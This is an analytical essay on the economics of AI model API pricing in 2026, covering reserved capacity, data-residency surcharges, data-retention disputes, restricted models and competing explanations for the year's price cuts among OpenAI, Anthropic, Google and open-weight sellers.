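Published uptime figures don't yet show that expensive service is more dependable. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* lists 100% uptime for seven of eight offers and no figure for the eighth, but those figures are from the day after the model's release. Some of the cheapest hosts of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also had 100% uptime on OpenRouter.

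### Rate limits and reserved capacity

API sellers set rate limits, which cap how much each customer can send in a given time. A customer who exceeds them gets an error, even when the API is working. To avoid this, a large customer can reserve capacity, paying by the hour for a fixed amount of throughput even if the throughput goes unused.

In a hypothetical example, a seller charges $5 per million tokens, or $60 an hour for reserved capacity of 20 million tokens an hour. Reserving is cheaper for a customer that uses more than 60% of the capacity, and at full use the price falls to $3 per million tokens. A company that uses all the capacity for eight hours a day and none for the other 16 pays $9 per million, which is $4 more than the pay-per-token price, in exchange for guaranteed capacity at busy times.

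Reserved capacity moves the cost of idle servers from the seller to the customer, so a higher price per token doesn't necessarily mean a higher markup. A reservation is most valuable during a shortage, when customers without one have to wait first.

### Steady quality and sudden withdrawal

A customer can also get answers from a model it didn't choose. Fable's safeguards redirect some biology and cybersecurity requests to Anthropic's Opus models, and at first they often flagged harmless ones. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that newer safeguards flag harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often. Research requests in the life sciences still go to Opus, so a drug company that pays for Fable may get a less capable model for its most important work.

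Companies need notice before a model is withdrawn so that they have time to test a replacement. *Claude Fable 5*, a page in the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lists the model's launch date as June 9, 2026. AWS promises not to retire the model before June 9, 2027, and to provide a "legacy" period of at least six months.

Customers lost access to the model within days of its launch. After a US government order, Anthropic announced that it "must abruptly disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5" for all its customers, as quoted in JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic apologized and later restored access. One day without service lowers a month's uptime to 96.7%, far below the uptime providers typically promise.

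Customers needed a different model, ideally from another developer, because the order affected the original model no matter who sold it. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), expected the dispute to end within 48 hours and another to follow six weeks later. He also thought foreign customers might gradually switch to models from their own countries. Open-weight models have an advantage here because a company that has downloaded the files can keep running them even if the developer stops offering the model.

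### An auction for "reliable" answers

*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* uses "reliable" to refer to accuracy rather than dependable service. In the auction that Rontogiannis and colleagues designed, a provider is "reliable" if its average score meets the customer's minimum. The experiments replayed recorded answers from real models through simulated providers, so they didn't test outages or rate limits.

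On graduate-level science questions, where two of four providers met the minimum, the auction price was 12% below the winner's list price. On school maths, where three of nine met it, the price was 37% above list because the winner's closest qualified rival had much higher costs. Including payments from the auction's trial phase, the figures are 10% below and 51% above.

Rontogiannis and colleagues assumed that costs equal average list prices divided by 1.25, which gives every provider the same margin. The best provider became the most used only after about 10,000 maths questions or 30,000 science questions, so the auction suits only large, repetitive jobs whose answers software can grade.

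A minimum standard raises the price when it excludes the rivals whose costs are close to the winner's, even if nobody charges extra for meeting it. A legal compliance requirement could have the same effect.

### What compliance costs

The most visible charge is for control over where the seller processes data. A company may need this because of privacy law, a contract with its own customers or a government's security rules. The table shows prices for standard and restricted processing, in dollars per million input / output tokens. The figures come from Anthropic's December prices, its August rate card, OpenAI's November prices and *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*.

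| Option | Model | Standard price | Restricted price | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, US only | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $8.80 / $44 | 10% |
| Amazon or Microsoft, US regions | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $8.80 / $44 | 10% |
| Microsoft, EU | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $9.60 / $48 | 20% |
| Amazon or Google, regional | Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $5.50 / $27.50 | 10% |
| Amazon GovCloud | Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $6 / $30 | 20% |
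| OpenAI, FedRAMP | GPT-6 Rosalind | $10 / $50 | $11 / $55 | 10% |

GovCloud is a separate part of Amazon's cloud for US government work, and FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

Restricting a request to one region raises the seller's costs, because the seller can't send daytime work from Europe to servers that are idle overnight in America. But the 10% surcharge is probably more than enough to cover this. If serving takes 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, as SemiAnalysis's estimate for Anthropic implies, the surcharge would pay for a two-thirds increase in serving cost. OpenAI includes data residency in ChatGPT Enterprise at no extra charge, though the subscription price may already cover it.

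The surcharge gives customers only partial control over their data. Anthropic's *Data residency* lists only two settings for processing, "us" and "global", and Anthropic stores data only in the United States. A European company that wants Claude to run in Europe has to find a cloud platform that offers it there. The US setting also covers only the model itself. Anthropic warns that if Claude connects to Slack or Google Drive, that service handles the data on its own terms.

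Compliance can also limit features. According to eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing* (2026), GPT-6 Astra requests with EU data residency can't use Fast mode and run at standard speed.

Most certificates and contract terms have no list price. US health privacy law requires a hospital to have a business associate agreement with an outside company before that company handles patient data. OpenAI offers one for eligible services if the customer uses zero data retention or modified monitoring. It also provides a SOC 2 Type 2 report, for which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls over a period of time. Some customers require audit records that show who has viewed their data.

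Liability terms set out who pays if the seller leaks data or someone sues over a model's output. A small host with $5 million in the bank can't credibly promise to cover a $50 million loss, so these terms favour large companies, even when those companies charge nothing for them.

### How long the seller keeps data

The dispute over Fable 5's data retention shows that a leading model can fail a customer's requirements. Under zero data retention, a seller discards requests and answers once it has processed them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it began keeping them for at least 30 days, because it could detect some kinds of misuse only by looking across many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention contracts. The 30-day minimum also applied to customers who bought access through AWS's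 Bedrock service, even though AWS (2026) advertised Fable 5 there as keeping data within AWS.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* calls Anthropic's retention policy a "big unforced error", since OpenAI and other rivals still offered zero retention. However, OpenAI also keeps logs for 30 days by default and has to approve each exception. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026) reports that Microsoft, which was reselling Fable 5, told its employees the day after launch not to use it for work. Mentat is a small curated news site, so that report needs confirmation.

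Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement in stages. With Fable 5.1, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls, and it let eligible customers use zero retention in the meantime. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pressure from enterprises. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by November 23, enterprise customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers. The 30-day minimum remains the default, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, and Anthropic can withdraw the temporary exception.

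It is unclear how much business Anthropic lost because of the policy. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter, along with unpopular Opus models, a strong competitor in Astra and possibly seasonal effects. These factors coincided, and Anthropic's revenue figures don't separate their effects.

Anthropic's response suggests that data retention terms work as a condition of sale. A bank that can't let a supplier keep its data for 30 days won't do so for a 10% discount. Anthropic changed the retention terms without changing Fable's input and output prices, although it cut the price of cache reads at the same time. Neither its August rate card nor OpenAI's price page lists a charge for zero retention.

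### Surcharge or exclusion

Excluding sellers can matter more than a surcharge. In an invented example, a hospital values a million tokens from a top closed model at $12 and a million from an open-weight model at $7. The table shows the most the closed model's seller could charge if it had no other rivals.

| Who can sell the open-weight model to the hospital | Price of the open-weight model | Most the closed model can cost |
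|---|---|---|
| Any host | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| Certified hosts, which charge 20% more | $1.20 | $6.20 |
| Nobody | – | $12.00 |

The 20% surcharge raises the closed model's maximum price by 20 cents, and removing the open-weight model raises it by $6. But competition could still push the price down if another approved seller offered the hospital an equally good closed model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell to regulated companies, so compliance rules leave at least three large developers in the market.

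Restrictions on Chinese AI are the clearest case of exclusion, but some target a company's own service rather than its models. In early 2025, Australia banned DeepSeek's apps and services from government devices, and Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Both measures were aimed at DeepSeek's own service. Microsoft also treated the service and the model differently that year. It barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app, partly because the data went to China, but sold access to DeepSeek's R1 model on Microsoft servers.

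A rule against the model itself is much harder to satisfy, because moving the model to an American server wouldn't help. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI developed by Chinese companies, with some exceptions. Private companies can adopt similar policies, and the US agencies' accusations of distillation in September 2026 gave cautious companies another reason to do so.

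Exclusion can also hurt expensive American sellers. Fable's retention terms shut it out of some companies that could still buy from OpenAI. When Anthropic published its August rate card, GovCloud offered Opus and Sonnet but not Anthropic's top models, Fable and Mythos, so government customers restricted to GovCloud couldn't buy them.

The effect of exclusion is hard to see in list prices because a seller charges its regulated and unregulated customers the same base rate. If it raised that rate to profit from hospitals and banks, it would lose customers who are free to use DeepSeek. It could instead charge regulated customers more for compliant service, but that surcharge is only 10% to 20%.

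Compliance also can't explain the gap between a company's own tiers. Anthropic's newer small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. With US-only processing, it costs $0.11 and $0.55, while Fable 5.2 costs $8.80 and $44. A customer that needs US processing still pays 80 times as much for Fable, so it must have some other reason to choose it.

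### Models that only vetted customers can buy

Like Mythos 5, Mythos 5.2 is a version of Fable that has fewer safeguards and is available only to authorized organizations, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2 for input, output, cache reads and fast mode.

A seller could profit from restricted access by charging more, because approved customers have few alternatives. Anthropic may have done so with its first restricted model, Mythos Preview, which cost more than twice as much as Fable 5. The later equal prices show that restricting who can buy a model doesn't automatically raise its price. They may reflect equal serving costs, competition from OpenAI or a wish to get the model to people who defend computer systems.

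OpenAI's restricted model for life sciences, GPT-6 Rosalind, costs the same as GPT-6 Astra, but its restricted GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much, at $20 and $100. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Cyber may cost more to run or monitor, or its customers may be willing to pay more to find a flaw before an attacker does.

### Open-weight models on certified clouds

Many compliance requirements apply to the company running the model. A certified cloud company can download an open-weight model, run it in an approved region, delete the data afterwards and sign the same health-data contract it signs for other services. If a customer cares only about how the host handles its data, this removes most of the closed model's compliance advantage. The remaining reasons to pay more for the closed model are any advantage in quality and the cost of approving another model.

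It doesn't remove the advantage if the customer's rules exclude Chinese models wherever they run. Such rules don't exclude an American open-weight model. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that in October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that Meta calls the most capable open-weight model from the United States. Patience argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price", because customers can use them as a bargaining tool.

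That argument applies to a regulated customer only if the open-weight model is good enough for the customer's work and an approved host sells it. If few hosts are approved, they face less competition, so they might charge more for the model than an ordinary gateway does. Comparing what certified and uncertified hosts charge for the same version of an open-weight model, served at the same speed, would show how much customers pay for certification alone.

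A company can also run the model itself. Muse Spark Open fits on two Mac Studios, Apple's desktop computers, so a law firm could keep every document in its own office and not depend on a seller's retention policy. The firm would have to maintain the system, and its cost per token could be high because a single firm can't fill large batches or keep the hardware busy all night. Even so, a slow local model may be the only option for a firm that can't send its documents to anyone.

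## The price cuts of 2026 and what explains them

Prices for new models went up before they came down in 2026. OpenAI's flagship in March, GPT-5.4, cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (2026). Its successor, GPT-5.5, came out on April 23 at $5 and $30, which Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026) calls the largest single increase in the series. In May, Tunguz's *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (2026) said that Google's Gemini prices were tripling each year and that OpenAI seemed to have subsidized its flagship before raising the price. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 at $10 and $50, double the price of Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

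Prices then changed direction. The table lists the main changes from late June, based on Woolf's timeline and the sellers' announcements and price pages. Prices are in dollars per million input / output tokens.

| Date (2026) | Seller | Change | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | OpenAI | Previews GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | $5 / $30, $2.50 / $15, $1 / $6 |
| June 30 | Anthropic | Releases Claude Sonnet 5 at an introductory price | $2 / $10 |
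| July 24 | Anthropic | Releases Opus 5 at Opus 4.8's price | $5 / $25 |
| July 30 | OpenAI | Cuts Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%, leaves Sol unchanged | Luna $0.20 / $1.20, Terra $2 / $12 |
| August 10 | Anthropic | Makes Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent | $2 / $10 |
| August 21 | OpenAI | Cuts GPT-5.6 Sol temporarily | $4 / $20 |
| September 1 | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5.1, cuts cache reads from $1 to $0.25 | $10 / $50 |
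| September 3 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 |
| September 22 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna | $2 / $10, $0.10 / $0.50 |
| September 22 | Anthropic | Releases Opus 5.5, cuts cache reads from $0.50 to $0.20 | $4 / $20 |
| September 29 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.1 Sol, cuts cache reads from $0.20 to $0.10 | $2 / $10 |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 |
| November 17 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra, cuts cache reads from $1 to $0.40 | $8 / $40 |
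| December 1 | Google | Ends the promotion on Gemini 4 Argon, which had cost half as much | $4 / $20 |

Also in July, Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot launched cheap models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost $3 and $15. By September, Meta was selling Muse Spark at $1.25 and $4.25, and SpaceX's Grok 4.7 cost $2 and $6 on prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, according to Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*.

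Most of the later cuts came with a new model. Only OpenAI's July and August cuts lowered the price of products customers were already buying, which makes them the easiest to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* notes that the July cut came three weeks after the models' launch, whereas such cuts often take months.

### The sellers' own reasons

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave lower costs as a reason. In July, OpenAI said the Luna and Terra cuts passed efficiency gains on to customers, and in September it credited improvements in inference and caching for the prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing than Opus 5 and that "its pricing reflects that" (quoted by Woolf). Input and output prices fell only 20%, but Anthropic estimated that typical work would cost 40% less because cache reads were 60% cheaper and the model used fewer tokens.

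A company has good reason to attribute a price cut to efficiency even if a competitor forced it. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would rather hear about efficiency than lost pricing power. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) reported analysts' warnings that lower prices could strain the two companies' finances before those share sales.

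OpenAI also wanted customers to do more with its models. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the July changes "expand the range of work that becomes practical", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*. OpenAI could say this whether it was earning a high markup or selling at a loss to gain customers.

### Four explanations and their predictions

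Lower serving costs, rivalry between the leading labs, cheap open-weight models and sales below cost could all have lowered prices. Each explanation implies a different pattern in which prices fall and when.

| Explanation | Prices that should fall most | Expected timing | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower serving cost | Models whose serving cost fell most | Soon after the savings, whatever rivals do | Very different cuts on models with similar savings |
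| Rivalry between leading labs | Models with a close equivalent from another leading lab | Soon after a rival's launch or price cut | Big cuts where leading rivals are still expensive |
| Cheap open-weight models | Models that an open-weight model can replace | After a good, cheap open-weight release | Big cuts to a price far below the open-weight one |
| Sales below cost | Models that attract new customers | Temporary cuts, with increases later | Permanent cuts that still cover serving costs |

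More than one of these explanations can be true. Lower costs let a seller cut its price, and competition gives it a reason to do so. Without a rival, the seller would keep much of the saving. In a standard textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist passes on only half of any reduction in marginal cost.

The spring price increases suggest that serving cost alone doesn't explain the cuts. Chips and software were improving then too, yet OpenAI doubled the price of its flagship. GPT-5.5 may have cost more to run than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI may also have thought that customers had no better alternative.

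### What Luna's launch price implies

OpenAI disclosed two savings the day before it cut Luna's price. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), better low-level code reduced serving costs by 20%, and better speculative decoding raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. If the second gain applies to all the remaining cost, the two compound to

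0.80 ÷ 1.15 = 0.696

so serving a token costs about 30% less than before. Luna's price fell by 80%.

Suppose that these were Luna's only savings and that OpenAI doesn't sell it below cost at the new price. Then a million output tokens cost OpenAI at most $1.20 after the savings and at most $1.20 ÷ 0.696 = $1.73 before them. The launch price was $6, so at least $4.27 of that, or 71%, was markup. The input price gives the same percentage because it also fell by 80%.

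Cost savings of this size couldn't have produced the cut on their own, so something else must account for most of it. If OpenAI had kept the same percentage markup, the output price would have dropped 30%, to about $4.17. A textbook monopolist whose costs fell from $1.73 to $1.20 would have cut the $6 price by only 26 cents.

The pricing of the other two models supports this. Terra's 20% cut matches the saving from better code, so lower costs could fully explain it. But OpenAI didn't cut Sol's price that day, even though it had used Sol to find the savings and the improved draft model in the speculative decoding was Sol's own. Sol customers did get a faster and cheaper Fast mode. If all three models had similar savings, OpenAI kept the whole benefit on Sol, passed it on for Terra, and cut Luna's price by far more than it saved.

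### How the calculation could fail

The 71% depends on how much Luna's serving cost really fell. If s is the saving as a share of the old cost and the new price at least covers the new cost, the minimum markup at launch is

1 − 0.20 ÷ (1 − s)

| Fall in Luna's serving cost | Minimum markup at launch |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 80% | 0% |

The true saving could be smaller than 30%. Luna may have gained little from experiments on Sol's draft model, the two figures may overlap, or some improvements may already have been running when OpenAI set the launch price. Any of these would raise the minimum markup to at most 80%.

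The more serious possibility is that OpenAI saved more than its two published numbers show. The company says that better load balancing, which spreads requests more evenly across its machines, "dramatically reduced" serving costs, but it gives no figure. It also describes tuning the serving software separately for different kinds of work. The two published numbers are therefore a minimum for the total saving across the company's models. For Luna's launch price to have been at cost, the total saving would have to reach 80%. That is a lot to find in a few weeks, though the improvements may have taken longer to develop.

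Idle servers could have made Luna expensive to run at first, since OpenAI began with a preview for a few partners. If the servers were half empty at launch and full after the price cut, that alone would have halved the cost per token. Together with the disclosed savings, this would have lowered the average cost by 65%, and the minimum markup over average cost at launch would be about 43%. But an extra token costs very little on a half-empty server, so the markup over marginal cost could still have been much higher.

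The remaining assumption is that OpenAI doesn't lose money on Luna now. If the new price covered only half the serving cost, the launch markup could have been as low as 43%. Prices from independent hosts are some evidence against a loss that large. They sell DeepSeek V4.1 Flash output at $0.60 to $1.20, and they have less reason to sell another company's model at a loss than OpenAI has to sell its own at a loss. But a host can underprice for a while to attract customers, and OpenAI hasn't published Luna's size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

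Even if the 71% figure is correct, it applies to a price that few people paid for long. OpenAI may have set $1 and $6 as opening prices that it expected to lower. In that case, it did earn the markup on each token sold at those prices, but the markup is little evidence of what OpenAI could have kept charging.

### Why the low-cost tier fell furthest

The next table compares prices in June or July with prices in December. The last column applies the old and new prices to the 100-turn agent session described earlier, with 14.4 million cache-read tokens, assuming both models use the same number of tokens.

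| Models compared | Earlier price | December price | Fall in input price | Fall in output price | Fall in cost of agent session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 | 20% | 20% | 65% |
| Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 | 60% | 67% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $1 / $5 | 60% | 67% | 76% |
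| GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 90% | 92% | 90% |

(The December price for Terra is twice the rate that OpenAI lists under its half-price scheme.)

Luna's prices fell the most on every measure, but the headline prices exaggerate the contrast with the top tier. The cost of long agent sessions on Fable fell by about two thirds, nearly all of it because cache reads became cheaper. The $10 and $8 headline prices leave out most of the bill for these sessions, so they understate how much competition affected the top models.

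Cheap open-weight models are the best explanation for the size of Luna's July cut. DeepSeek's V4 Pro then cost $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output, according to Tom's Hardware. Without caching, a job with three input tokens per output token cost about four times as much on Luna at its launch price as on V4 Pro. OpenAI would have had to cut Luna's price by 76% to match V4 Pro on that job, and the 80% cut put Luna 17% below it. With ten input tokens per output token, a 67% cut would have matched V4 Pro, and the 80% cut put Luna 39% below it. Woolf reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, on which Luna would have compared unfavorably with V4 Pro without the cut.

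Other leading labs put less pressure on prices at that level. Luna had launched at the same input price as Claude Haiku 4.5, and after the cut it cost a fifth as much. Willison notes that Luna also undercut Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and he moved a demonstration site from that model to Luna the same day. A much smaller cut would have been enough if OpenAI had been considering only Anthropic and Google.

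The September cut doesn't fit the open-weight explanation as well, because DeepSeek had raised its prices in the meantime. The April version of V4 Flash cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, while V4.1 Flash cost $0.15 and $0.60 off-peak and twice that at peak hours. GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.20 and $1.20, already cost less than the peak rate on input and the same on output. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Luna at half the input price, and told VentureBeat that the new rates were permanent. Other cheap sellers may have mattered more by then. Franzen lists models from Meta, Xiaomi, MiniMax and LongCat, as well as DeepSeek, at $1.50 or less for a million tokens of input and a million of output together. Fable 5.1 and Astra, both priced at $10 and $50, competed only with each other.

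OpenAI would have to sell much more to make up for a cut this deep. If Luna cost 10 cents per million input tokens to serve, the July cut reduced OpenAI's margin from 90 cents to 10 cents, and Luna would have to sell nine times as many input tokens to earn the same amount. That is possible for a cheap model, since low prices make new uses worthwhile. The cut would also make sense if OpenAI expected to lose most of Luna's customers at the old price.

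Luna also competed with OpenAI's own more expensive models. A seller without rivals avoids making its cheap version too attractive, for the reasons Mussa and Rosen gave. But OpenAI advertised that Luna beat Fable 5 on a test of professional work for almost 99% less per task, and suggested using Sol to plan a coding job and Luna to carry it out. This is hard to explain without competition, unless OpenAI wanted to free scarce computing capacity by moving easy work off Sol. That may have been part of the reason, since OpenAI said demand was growing faster than capacity.

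Anthropic released its low-cost model Haiku 5.5 in October, about two weeks after GPT-6 Luna, and by December was charging the same prices as Luna on shorter prompts, $0.10 and $0.50. Google's cheapest Gemini 4 model, however, costs 15 times as much as Luna, which is evidence against any explanation that requires every leading lab to match the lowest price.

### Rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic

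Woolf sees "a clear tit-for-tat" in the timeline. From July 30 to September 1, OpenAI and Anthropic alternated announcements every 11 days: OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra, Anthropic made Sonnet 5's price permanent, OpenAI cut Sol's price, and Anthropic cut the price of Fable's cache reads. I find the pattern less convincing than it looks, because two companies that announce something every few weeks will often seem to be responding to each other.

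The releases covered on September 22 show why it is hard to tell whether the two companies set prices in response to each other. VentureBeat published Franzen's story on GPT-6 that day, and *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) followed 43 minutes later. Neither company is likely to have chosen its price in response to the other's announcement that day, but they could have been responding to earlier cuts or to what they expected the other to do. Opus 5.5 also remained twice the price of GPT-6 Sol.

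Subscriptions provide better evidence. Anthropic was worried about computing capacity and had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans and sell it only through API pricing. In July it decided to keep the model in its Max and Team Premium plans, with a limit on use. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol and perhaps from Kimi. Lower serving costs probably don't explain it, since scarce capacity gave Anthropic a reason to restrict Fable. Willison is inferring the motive, but it is hard to think of a more likely one.

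Sol's August cut also fits the rivalry explanation fairly well. It came four weeks after the release of Opus 5, which had the same input price as Sol before the cut and cost $5 less for output. The cut brought Sol below Opus 5 on both. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) names Anthropic and Chinese models as the competition. Kimi K3, at $3 for input and $15 for output, was still cheaper than Sol after the cut.

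### Were the low prices below cost?

Some of the cuts were temporary, as one would expect of a loss-making offer. The August price for Sol was due to end on November 21 at the earliest, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The gateway Vercel took another 50% off until September 18, so its customers paid $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Vercel's *GPT-5.6 Sol is now 50% off a lower price*). If Vercel was paying OpenAI the list price, it lost $2 on every million input tokens.

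Four days after that offer ended, OpenAI made $2 and $10 the permanent price of GPT-6 Sol. This suggests the low price was not a short-lived subsidy, though a company with patient investors can sell at a loss for years at a price it calls permanent. GPT-6 Sol may also cost much less to run than GPT-5.6 Sol. Woolf calls GPT-6 Sol a dud and says that GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later, was the version that performed comparably to Astra.

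A promotional price doesn't have to be below cost either. A seller with a 70% gross margin can halve its price for three months and still make money on every token. Anthropic also made Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent, which would be strange if it had been losing money on each sale. Without serving costs for each model, sales below cost can't be ruled out, but they aren't needed to explain any of the price cuts, except possibly some gateway discounts.

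### The same price for Fable and Astra

OpenAI matched Anthropic's top price twice. It released Astra at $10 and $50 two days after Fable 5.1, then lowered the price to $8 and $40 with GPT‑6.2 Astra, eight days after Anthropic made the same cut with Fable 5.2. Willison (2026) observes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that both November models cost 80% of what their predecessors did.

Similar costs could put two prices in the same range, but they are a poor explanation for prices that agree to the dollar and fall by the same percentage within eight days, since the companies have different models and chip contracts. If costs determined the prices, the cache rates should also match, but Astra's is twice Fable's. In the 100-turn session, Fable 5.2 costs $6.63 and Astra costs $9.50.

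Imitation explains the exact prices better, and it also occurs below the top tier. OpenAI temporarily charged $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. Anthropic chose the same price for Opus 5.5, and Meta's Muse Wonder also costs the same, according to Franzen's article on Fable 5.2. Google doubled Argon's price to $4 and $20 in December. OpenAI matched Sonnet 5's price of $2 and $10 with GPT-6 Sol. Sellers seem to treat a few round prices as reference points and choose one for each new model.

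This may not amount to strong competition. By Bertrand's argument, OpenAI should have undercut Anthropic if it could still make a profit, but it only matched Anthropic's price. OpenAI may have lacked the capacity to serve more customers, expected Anthropic to respond within days, or thought buyers would care more about quality than a few cents. In the last case, the two companies could be competing fiercely on model quality while still charging a large markup.

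The cut itself looks like competition. Anthropic could have used Fable 5.2's better scores on most of the tests it published to justify keeping the prices at $10 and $50, but it lowered them to 20% below Astra's. Even if its serving costs had fallen, it would have had less reason to cut prices without a serious rival. Google's Carbon may put more pressure on both companies, because it costs half as much and scored close to Astra on two of the coding tests that Anthropic published, one of them at only a medium effort setting. In early November, only selected customers could use Carbon. If Fable's and Astra's prices don't change now that it is on sale more widely, buyers must either see a difference that those scores don't measure or be slow to switch.

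### Increases on the calendar

The events of 2026 came too close together to separate the four explanations properly. In July alone, OpenAI's serving costs fell, Anthropic released a stronger Opus, and three other companies released cheap models. List prices also leave out private discounts, so a lab could have been cutting prices for its largest customers well before July, or could be offsetting a list-price cut by giving them smaller discounts.

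Some scheduled increases may be more informative, because the models won't change. OpenAI's promotion on GPT-5.6 Sol runs through November 30, after which the old price of $5 and $30 would make it far more expensive than its successor. Google plans to double the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash to $1.50 and $7.50 on January 1, 2027. If most Flash customers stay, they have fewer good alternatives than the number of cheap models suggests. If Google postpones the increase, much as Anthropic dropped the one it had planned for Sonnet 5, falling costs would be a weak explanation, because Google had already settled the model and the planned price, while competitors' offers could still change.
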